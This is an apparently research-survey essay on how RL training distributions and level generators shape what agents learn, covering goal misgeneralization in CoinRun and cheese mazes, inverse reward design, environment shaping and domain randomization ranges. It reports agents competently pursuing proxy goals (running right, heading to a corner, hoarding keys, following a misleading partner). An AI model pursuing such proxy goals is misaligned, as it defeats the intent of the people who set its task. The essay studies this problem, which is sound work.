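The margin C sets how bad a result has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' earlier, semi-formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward under the true goal but doesn't formally define "low". C provides a threshold, although someone still has to choose it. If C is above zero, some levels belong to neither type, because pursuing the proxy goal there reduces reward under the true goal, but by no more than C.

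If every training level is non-distinguishing, further training creates no pressure to change a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. This can happen even without what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity, which requires the two goals to share all their optimal policies. Suppose a few of the training mazes have the cheese walled off. Any behaviour is optimal there for a mouse that wants cheese, but not for one that wants to reach the corner, so the training is unambiguous by their definition. The reward would still never penalize running to the corner.

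Friedl and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly, so the rules "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" produce the same answers throughout training. The rules differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding such code to the training set would not help, because the engineer cannot label it reliably.

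### When distinguishing levels are rare

Training sets often contain some distinguishing levels, but few of them. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and use three quantities:

- α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- β is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing.
- ε is how far below the best possible average return a policy can be when training stops.

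The remaining levels in each distribution are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training could accept at least one policy that is perfectly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than βC of the true return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level and, in doing so, loses more than C on each distinguishing level. By definition, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 on a distinguishing level, because returns are scaled to a range of that size, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

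Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing. The policy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may produce it. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the same policy can lose as much as 0.9 on average, and with C = 0.5 it must lose more than 0.45.

In most projects nobody knows ε, because nobody knows the best possible return. If an agent's average return levels off 0.02 below the optimum, that average alone can't show whether the agent is slightly clumsy on every level or completely ignores the cheese on 2% of them.

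Rare distinguishing levels are still much better than none, because longer or more accurate training reduces ε. The policy in the proof loses more than αC in training, so training rules it out once ε is no larger than αC. With C = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, this condition holds when at least 4% of the training levels are distinguishing. But at 4%, a policy that pursues the proxy goal on only a quarter of the distinguishing levels loses at most 0.01, so training might not rule it out.

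The theorem shows which policies training may accept, but it doesn't predict which of them a particular learning algorithm will find. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze experiments, agents trained on a fixed distribution did pursue the proxy goal when distinguishing levels made up less than about 1% to 10% of that distribution, depending on the task. The researchers also prove that an idealised method that trains against the worst possible distribution avoids the problem.

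These results assume the reward is correct on the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. Designers usually check a reward on ordinary cases first. If the reward is wrong on the distinguishing levels, adding more of them can make matters worse. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for the code example. If the engineer makes mistakes in training the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will copy the engineer's judgement, mistakes included, because that earns the most reward.

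### Sampling frequency and the size of the reward

The training distribution also determines how much each level counts, because the objective J(π) weights each level's return V by its probability. Doubling a level's probability has the same effect on its weighted return as doubling all its rewards. The probabilities must still add up to one, but dividing them all by a common factor doesn't change which policy is best. For example, if a level with probability 10% becomes twice as likely relative to the rest, its new probability is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, and the other levels' probabilities are also divided by 1.1. Multiplying each level's rewards by its own positive constant is therefore equivalent to changing how often each level is sampled.

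Multiplying a level's rewards and drawing the level more often have the same effect on the objective but different effects on learning. A designer could make up for a level that appears once in a million episodes by multiplying its rewards by a million. But the agent would still meet the level only once in a million episodes and would then receive one enormous correction, whereas drawing the level more often would give the agent repeated practice.

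Neither change affects the optimal policy if the agent can recognise each level, as with the agent that can see the maze exit. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) make this condition more precise in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. When the agent acts, its observations so far must be enough to identify the level. The frequencies of the other levels then don't affect the best action, provided that training never gives zero probability to a level that occurs in deployment. If the observations leave several levels possible, the best action depends on how likely each one is.

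### The hidden pedestrian

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that may hide a pedestrian about to step out. Slowing down always prevents a collision but carries a penalty of 1 for the lost time. Driving on carries no penalty if nobody is there and a penalty of 100 if somebody is. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the average penalty for driving on is 100p, so slowing down is better when p is above 1%.

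| Chance of a pedestrian | Collision penalty | Average cost of slowing | Average cost of driving on | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true frequency) | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | Drive on |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 50% (level generator) | 100 | 1 | 50 | Slow down |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1 | 50 | Slow down |

Raising the generator's chance of a pedestrian from 0.1% to 50% has the same effect on this choice as multiplying the collision penalty by 500. Nobody could tell from the trained car's behaviour which of the two the designer changed.

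The frequency matters only while the pedestrian is hidden. Once the pedestrian steps out, the car can see what kind of level it is in, and braking is best whatever the frequency was.

Engineers have a good reason to choose 50%, since at the true frequency 999 of every 1,000 episodes would teach the car nothing about pedestrians. But training at 50% also teaches the car to slow down at every parked van. An engineer who knows the true frequency can correct for this by weighting each episode by its true probability divided by its probability in training. Episodes with a pedestrian then count 1/500 as much, and episodes without one count about twice as much. With these weights, the average penalty for driving on is again 0.1, compared with 1 for slowing down.

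Designers may not want this correction. With the original numbers, the best policy hits a pedestrian once in every 1,000 times it passes a van. Most designers would find this unacceptable, which suggests that a penalty of 100 was too small to begin with. They would not notice the mistake while they kept using the 50% generator.

A goal stated as a limit instead of a penalty still depends on frequency. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) recommends that designers specify how often certain events may happen and let the algorithm find suitable penalties. These frequencies are measured over the situations that the agent encounters in training. Suppose the designer allows a collision in at most 0.2% of episodes. At the true frequency, a car that never slows down meets this limit. With the 50% generator, the car has to slow down at least 99.6% of the time.

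### Giving an agent practice without changing its odds

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of hidden frequencies in two environments. In the first, built with MiniHack, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct 70% of the time. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10, so always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3. The apple would be the better choice only if it were correct more than about 77% (10/13) of the time.

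When training levels were drawn at random, the apple was correct 70% of the time, but the agent struggled to get through the rooms and its average return levelled off at about 1. An algorithm that selected levels on which the agent did badly also changed how often the apple was correct. The better fruit to choose therefore kept switching, and this agent did worst. Jiang and colleagues got much better results by letting the algorithm choose the rooms while keeping the apple correct 70% of the time.

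This solution is less useful if the agent must practise on the hidden feature. In the second environment, a racing car can't see patches of black ice, on which it can neither brake nor accelerate. In the true distribution, about 6% of the track is icy on average. Jiang and colleagues let an algorithm choose which tracks the car practised on, but added a second simulator. At every step, this simulator copied the car's position and speed, then redrew the hidden ice using the true probabilities, given what the car had experienced so far. The car learned from what happened in the second simulator, so it could get more practice on ice without learning to expect ice everywhere.

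The table gives average scores on Formula 1 tracks, over 10 training runs:

| Training method | Ice at its true frequency | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 |
| Algorithm chooses tracks and ice | 543 | 43 |
| Algorithm chooses tracks only | 618 | 75 |
| Algorithm chooses both, with the second simulator | 616 | 195 |

Jiang and colleagues had warned that a car trained on too much ice would become overcautious, but the uncorrected algorithm gave the car less ice than random sampling did. They suggest that it favoured ice-free tracks because returns there are higher, which leaves more room for a large shortfall.

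The correction is possible only if the simulator can restart from any state and someone knows or can estimate the true probability of ice.

### Reading a reward as evidence

In the cases so far, the reward function was correct and the training distribution determined how much of it the agent learned. But designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and a reward may be wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind.

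In one example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps made of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and if it takes the reward literally, it may drive through the lava. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

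The method makes this argument with probabilities. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w be the weights that Alice really wants, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and φ̃ the average feature counts of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training maps. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

so Alice is more likely to write down a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her real standards. Here β expresses how reliable a designer she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to w.

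On maps without lava, the lava count is zero whatever the robot does, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. If the robot's beliefs about the different weights are independent, it is therefore exactly as uncertain about the lava weight after Alice's choice as before. Similarly, if two sensors give the same reading on every training square, the training maps provide evidence only about the sum of their weights, and the robot can't tell which sensor to trust when their readings later differ.

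To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples several plausible reward functions and chooses the path that does best under the least favourable one. In small gridworlds with 5% lava, robots using this method avoided the lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The robot then had to use a weighted sum of raw sensor readings to explain behaviour planned from the labels, which is harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the readings. The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

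*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, so no single reward has to work in all of them. The method treats each reward as evidence from its own environment and combines them to estimate what the designer wants.

Both methods need a record of the training environments as well as the reward, because a robot given only Alice's reward function could not know that she had never tested it on lava. A scenario program could provide much of that record.

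### Tuning that papers leave out

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use the term environment shaping for the changes that engineers make to a simulated task so that an agent can learn it, including changes to the reward, the starting states, the goals, the rule for ending an episode, and what the agent can observe and do. They argue that most people who train robots in simulation spend their effort on shaping and leave the learning algorithm largely unchanged. Many papers describe the resulting environment but don't give a procedure that others could repeat for a new robot or task.

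To measure the effect, Park and colleagues took three standard robot tasks, removed one kind of shaping at a time, and trained a new policy each time. They tested all the policies in a version of the task with no shaping. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training environment | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shaped | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Simple, sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
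| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |

For the humanoid, ending the episode when the robot fell mattered more than the shaped reward. Varied starting states were essential for the hand but made little difference to the four-legged robot. The hand scored far better with a single goal, possibly because the unshaped test also used a single goal. That wouldn't explain why the four-legged robot did so much worse with one. Ending failed episodes early had practically no effect on the four-legged robot in Park and colleagues' figures, although they write that it helps on all three tasks.

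The paper also found that engineers can't reliably improve the environment by changing one part at a time. In each task, this approach could get stuck at a setting that could be improved only by changing two or more parts together. The best reward therefore depends on the other design choices, including the distributions of starting states and goals.

Some distributions of starting positions are hard to write down. Placing a four-legged robot at random on rough ground usually puts its feet inside the terrain, so engineers let it walk there from a flat area. To train a humanoid to get up after a fall, they drop it from a height and start training from the positions it lands in. How often each position occurs then depends on the simulator's physics and the height of the drop.

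Engineers typically train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the environment and train again. If a robot learns an unwanted habit, an engineer may add starting states in which the habit fails, without changing the reward. The training distribution then reflects the engineer's judgement about what the robot should do, which a reader who sees only the published reward function would miss.

### The distribution-shift objection

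A critic could reply that this is ordinary distribution shift, in which a learned model does worse on data unlike its training data. On this view, the reward function already specifies the task completely, because it gives +1 for reaching the cheese on every possible level. The agent only lacks enough data to learn it.

Much of this is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the mouse's failure to a distribution shift, and Jiang and colleagues treat the effects of hidden ice as covariate shift (a change in how often different inputs occur). If an agent can recognise every level, a level's rarity matters mostly because the agent gets less practice on it, and more data of the right kind would help.

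The reply fails for the hidden pedestrian, because even an agent that knew the whole reward function couldn't work out whether to slow down without knowing how common pedestrians are. A car trained with pedestrians at 50% has learned the right policy for that distribution, and a better learning algorithm would only make it slow down more consistently. The designer has to supply the real frequency through the training distribution, because the reward function doesn't contain it.

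The critic's objection is stronger for the mouse, since the reward function does cover every level. But the usual learning algorithms use only the rewards from levels the agent has visited. If the cheese is always in the corner, those rewards fit reaching the cheese and reaching the corner equally well. The usual check for distribution shift, testing on new levels, would miss this if the levels came from the same generator, because the cheese would still be in the corner.

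Nothing in the training data makes the corner the wrong goal either. A designer might have wanted the mouse in the corner and used the cheese only to mark the spot. For that designer, a mouse that ran to the corner after someone moved the cheese would have generalised correctly.

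## Spurious cues that level generators create

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, the platform game from Cobbe and colleagues' overfitting experiments, is the standard example of an agent learning to pursue a side effect of how its levels were generated. The generator starts the player at the far left of every level and puts the coin, the only reward, at the far right, so the player has to get past all the obstacles to reach it. This placement caused no trouble in the original experiments because the test levels came from the same generator. The best agents, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, collected the coin in about 98% of new ones. But an equally skilled player that ran to the right and ignored coins would have earned the same reward.

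Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training reward was correct.

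Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. When 2% of the training levels had random placement, agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. The thresholds in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes were similar. An agent that always runs right picks up many randomly placed coins by accident, so in the 2% mixture it would have lost its reward on fewer than 2% of the levels.

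Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different remedy, varying the coin's position in every training level but only within a band at the right-hand end. A band covering the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

Accidental pickups make the scores in such tests hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. The agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

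Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible as another test of whether their agent ignored it, and the agent's reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues estimated how well an agent would do if it couldn't see the coin. Their own agent did somewhat better than that when the coin was visible, so it may not have ignored coins completely.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random in a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

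In CoinRun, a narrow band was enough, possibly because the player crosses the whole level from left to right. An agent that has learned to run right until it sees the coin, and then go for it, will find most coins. But a mouse that has learned to head for the corner and look for cheese only there will miss cheese in the rest of the maze.

The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner seems to depend on distance. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares nearest the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Predictions based on three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".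 The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby affects the agent's choice.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on its location. When they then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape. Both groups used convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network, so knowing the type of network isn't enough to predict which feature an agent will follow.

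In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still collected all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

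### How generators produce these cues

The table sorts such cues by the feature of the generator that creates them.

| Feature of the generator | Example | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | The coin is always at the far right | Run right |
| Features or objects that always occur together | The target is always both yellow and a line | Go to anything yellow |
| Constant ratio | There are two chests for every key | Collect every key |
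| Guaranteed solution | Every maze has a path to the goal | If one corridor is blocked, the goal is down the other |
| One random draw used twice | One difficulty setting affects both the length of a level and its obstacles | Many obstacles mean that the coin is far away |
| Fixed order | Danger always comes first | Keep preparing for danger |

Designers usually guarantee on purpose that levels can be solved. Brown and Young's generator makes each square a wall with probability 0.2 and discards any maze with an empty square that the agent can't reach. This avoids wasting training time on impossible mazes, but the agent never practises recognising an impossible task. An agent that sees only part of a maze can also use the guarantee to infer something about the rest.

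Reusing a random draw can be deliberate too. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 and uses it to set the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues found that this produced a useful mix of easy and hard levels. MiniHack's river program similarly shuffles its list of terrains once for both rivers.

Shah and colleagues' gridworld is an example of a fixed order. The agent collects apples and avoids monsters, and it can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had practised without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one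 trained on 200-step episodes. The length of the training episodes therefore determined whether the agent learned that shields are useful only when there are monsters.

Other researchers trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an unknown order. During training, a partner sometimes accompanied the agent and always took the correct route. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that took a wrong route. The agent followed it, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, and a less competent agent would have done less damage.

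### Checking a generator before training

Designers can look for such cues without training an agent. For the cheese maze, a designer could do the following:

1. Sample many levels, such as 1,000 mazes.
2. For every empty square, record some features, such as its distance from each corner and from the mouse's starting position, and whether it contains the cheese.
3. Measure how well each feature predicts where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict their agent's choices, and the same method would work here.
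4. For each strong predictor, build test levels in which it gives the wrong answer, changing as little else as possible.

If a cue holds in all 1,000 sampled levels, the designer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of the levels the generator produces. The designer has to judge such a cue, because the statistics can't distinguish it from the cheese, which also predicts the reward perfectly.

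A table of correlations would leave out features that never vary. If the coin is always in the same position, for example, that position has no correlation with anything. The designer should therefore also list everything that stays constant.

Another check is to write a simple script that follows the suspected cue and measure its return on the training levels. If a script that runs right and avoids obstacles earns nearly the maximum reward in CoinRun, an agent has little incentive to learn about coins. Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder script of this kind on the test levels.

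Sampling starting positions isn't enough to find cues that develop over time. The shield problem appears only after a competent player has destroyed the monsters, so to see it the designer would have to run such a player in episodes longer than those used in training.

All these checks depend on someone choosing what to measure. A designer would probably record the positions of keys and chests but might not think of the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen. There are also too many combinations of features to test them all. Shah and colleagues point out that designers often miss the relevant kinds of variety even in image classification, a comparatively simple task. Their examples of features that never change in training include the absence of a pandemic or a major war. No sample from the generator would reveal that an agent depends on one of these.

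A cue is sometimes easier to find in the trained policy. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In its gridworld, the goal and some lava were always in the same places. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and not step into lava, but not how to go around lava or look for the goal. The agent got stuck when Marton moved the goal and lava, and retraining with random positions fixed the problem. This inspection works for small trees, but nobody can read a policy with millions of parameters this way.

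Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to generate possible goals automatically. It compared the ordinary levels with images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward from the new levels. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person had to choose between them only once, by looking at one image for each. After further training with the coin reward, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. The algorithm still needed levels in which the coin was somewhere else.

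### Predicting which goal an agent learns

An audit can find several goals that fit the training levels. Brown and Young studied which of these goals agents learn. Of the 108 agents in their maze experiments, 12 trained on a single object and 96 trained on one object and then another. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The 276 test pairings used 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape that never appeared as a training goal.

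Of the features, crosses had the most influence and the colour black the least. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. When the objects did share a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends on the difference between their values:

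P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and its features share the increase. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that their values start at zero and that the target is 1. An agent that trains on red crosses and then on red rings ends up with these values:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
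| After further training on red rings | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The agent learns the remaining 0.5, which is split equally between red and ring. If it must then choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross more often, although its latest training rewarded rings.

In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to all their agents together, including 190 additional agents trained with other objects in the mazes. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

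The most recent goal was not enough to predict an agent's preferences, since a version of the model that ignored earlier stages did worse than the full model. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably if the two objects shared a feature, as in the example above. Across all agents, though, a version that ignored the order did almost as well as the full model.

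These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Brown and Young also placed their objects at random, so the study doesn't show when an agent will prefer a location to an object, as in CoinRun. The most useful finding for a designer is probably that early goals persist. If an agent has learned to follow a cue, correcting the generator later may not remove the habit.

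### Whether the agent has a goal

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that such an agent "has" a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it is pursuing some reward and one in which it is a device that follows fixed rules, such as "turn left at a wall". They count the agent as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable.

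They tested this definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. They constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the definition works in clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

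Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, in which an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want anything, and its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measurements show only how well a particular model of goals and agents fits a system. One of their arguments is that a mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and that each further distinction would require another test.

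They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the networks contained no trace of their tasks, because a different classifier might have found one.

Mini and colleagues did find such a trace by looking at the mouse network's activity instead of its weights. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. By changing just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, they could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze. This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's position and uses it to choose a route. But the mouse often goes to the corner instead, so they describe the network as having several goals that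 depend on the situation.

Parts of a single agent can fit different goals. PPO trains the policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable. The critic gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, but the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 cases.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent observes everything, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the researcher can design those environments. CoinRun researchers can design any level, but their agents neither act optimally nor generalise perfectly.

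A designer can still use "runs to the right" as a prediction without deciding whether it describes a real goal. Both "runs to the right" and "runs to the wall" fitted the agent's behaviour in the ordinary levels, but only the first predicted what the agent would do at the permeable wall. Somebody had to think of the second description before building a level that could rule it out.

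## Domain randomization ranges as statements of what should not matter

If a designer knows that a feature should not guide the agent, the simplest protection is to vary it at random during training. Domain randomization does this for several features at once. The designer specifies a range for each feature, and the simulator repeatedly draws values from it. Robotics engineers use the method mainly because simulators are inaccurate. They don't know exactly how slippery a real floor will be, so they train the robot on simulated floors with a range of friction values and hope the real floor falls within it.

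The resulting table is one of the shortest descriptions of a training distribution in use. It also lists the differences between situations that the robot is supposed to handle without failing, information that the reward function usually lacks.

### From a table of ranges to a trained policy

Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, describe an open-source robot simulator in which the procedure works roughly as follows:

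1. The designer lists the parameters to vary, such as the mass of a body part or the position of a camera. Each entry has a range, a sampling distribution (uniform, log-uniform or Gaussian) and an operation, since the drawn value can replace the default, be added to it or multiply it.
2. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel and gives each copy its own values.
3. It draws some values once, when the simulation starts, and others at the start of each episode. It applies disturbances such as pushes at intervals during an episode.
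4. After a short stretch of simulated time, the learning algorithm updates the policy using the experience of all the copies together.

The bicycle robot described below was trained with 4,096 copies, each taking 24 steps between updates. Each update used 98,304 steps, although those steps covered less than half a second of riding per copy. If an action works on grippy ground but fails on slippery ground, the successes make the policy more likely to repeat it and the failures make it less likely, so the policy moves towards whatever works best on average.

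In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) analyse this procedure for linear systems, the simplest kind in control theory. At every update, their algorithm samples several systems, averages their gradients and takes one step. With the same amount of computation, this gave better controllers than training on a fixed sample of systems. They also prove that the algorithm finds the best controller, but the proof requires a starting controller that already keeps every system in the range stable. It also requires a range so narrow that, by their formula, no two systems differ by more than about 0.00002, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the ranges robot builders use.

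### A range table, row by row

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a two-wheeled robot that rode a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 metres per second. Their table of ranges is short enough to give in full, with a reading of each row added:

| Parameter | Range | What the robot has to cope with |
|---|---|---|
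| Static and dynamic friction | 0.5 to 1.2 each | Surfaces with quite different grip, though not ice |
| Mass | 90% to 110% of the nominal value | Small errors in the model, or a light load |
| Centre of mass | ±3 cm in each direction | Equipment mounted slightly off-centre |
| Pushes, every 2 to 12 seconds | Up to 0.6 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways | Knocks |
| External force | ±2 newtons | A weak, steady pull |
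| Joint friction | 0 to 0.03 | Joints that move less freely than in the model |
| Starting height | 0 to 20 cm | A small drop at the start |
| Starting roll | ±0.04 radians (about 2°) | A slight lean at the start |
| Starting speed | 0 to 2 m/s | A rolling start |

Most rows give a range within which the robot should behave acceptably. The last row, a rolling start, is a training aid. Jenelten and colleagues included it because it let the simulated robots discover stable riding almost at once. The numbers alone don't show which rows describe the real world and which are training aids.

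The table has no row for delays, which matter a lot for fast robots. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to sprint and made its simulated motors respond up to 20 milliseconds late. At 6.5 metres per second, the robot covers 13 cm in that time.

Their results also show that including a disturbance in the training range does not guarantee that the robot will withstand it. In simulation, the humanoid recovered from every push of the largest size used in training when it ran at 1 or 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its joints being close to their torque limits. The training commands also stopped at 5.5 metres per second, so the robot had less chance to practise recovering from strong pushes at its top speed.

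Such combinations are easy to miss because a table lists each parameter separately. If a simulator draws five parameters independently, such as friction, mass and the three coordinates of the centre of mass, the chance that all five fall in their least favourable tenth is 1 in 100,000. If it draws them once for each of 4,096 robots, the whole training run will probably include no such robot.

### How one row can hide a distribution

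Dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding tyre, cannot exceed static friction, which acts before the tyre slides. For the friction row, the simulator by default draws both values independently, then lowers the dynamic value to match the static one if it is higher. Half of all draws need this correction, so half the robots ride on surfaces where the two values are equal.

Jenelten and colleagues noticed the pile-up and changed the procedure. They draw the dynamic value first and then draw the static value between that number and 1.2. The two methods use the same ranges but produce different surfaces:

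| Method | Average dynamic friction | Average static friction | Share of draws with equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.73 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Modified | 0.85 | 1.03 | Practically none |

The modified method gives the robot noticeably more grip on average. As with the constraints in a Scenic program, two researchers could copy the published ranges correctly and still train on different distributions.

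### Ignoring a parameter or adapting to it

Randomizing a wall's colour and randomizing a tool's weight call for different behaviour, even though a table of randomization ranges lists them the same way. The agent should ignore the wall's colour because the best action usually doesn't depend on it. The best grip force depends on the tool's weight, so the agent has to either find a force that works tolerably for every weight or work out the weight and adjust.

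*Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used robot simulator, treats both kinds together and states that broad randomization makes policies invariant to the parameters. That accurately describes the aim for textures and lighting. For mass and friction, it holds only if "invariant" refers to the robot's success, not its actions.

How often the simulator draws new values helps determine which behaviour the agent can learn. If an object's weight stays constant for a whole episode, the agent can estimate it in the first second and use that estimate later. If the simulator redraws the weight at every step, earlier estimates are useless, and the agent can only learn a compromise that works acceptably across the range.

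Some designers avoid the second kind of randomization. In *TDC*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm for tasks such as opening doors and wiping a whiteboard, varying backgrounds, lighting and cameras but not contact physics. They argue that varying both is intractable for a policy that works from camera images. Their policy predicts the arm's movements and the directions in which it should press, hold firm or give way. These directions depend on the shape of the objects. The physical parameters still matter, but a person sets the stiffness and force at deployment instead of the designer specifying a training range for them. The robot succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials and 90% of disturbed ones.

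### What a wide range costs

Suppose a robot arm has to hold up an object, and the best upward force is equal to the object's weight θ. In training, θ is uniform between m − w and m + w, and the penalty at each step is the square of the error. An agent that can't sense the weight and has no memory must use one force, a, for every object. Its average penalty is

E[(a − θ)²] = (a − m)² + w²/3.

The best choice is a = m, which leaves a loss of w²/3, the variance of the uniform distribution. Doubling the width therefore quadruples this minimum loss, and better training cannot reduce it.

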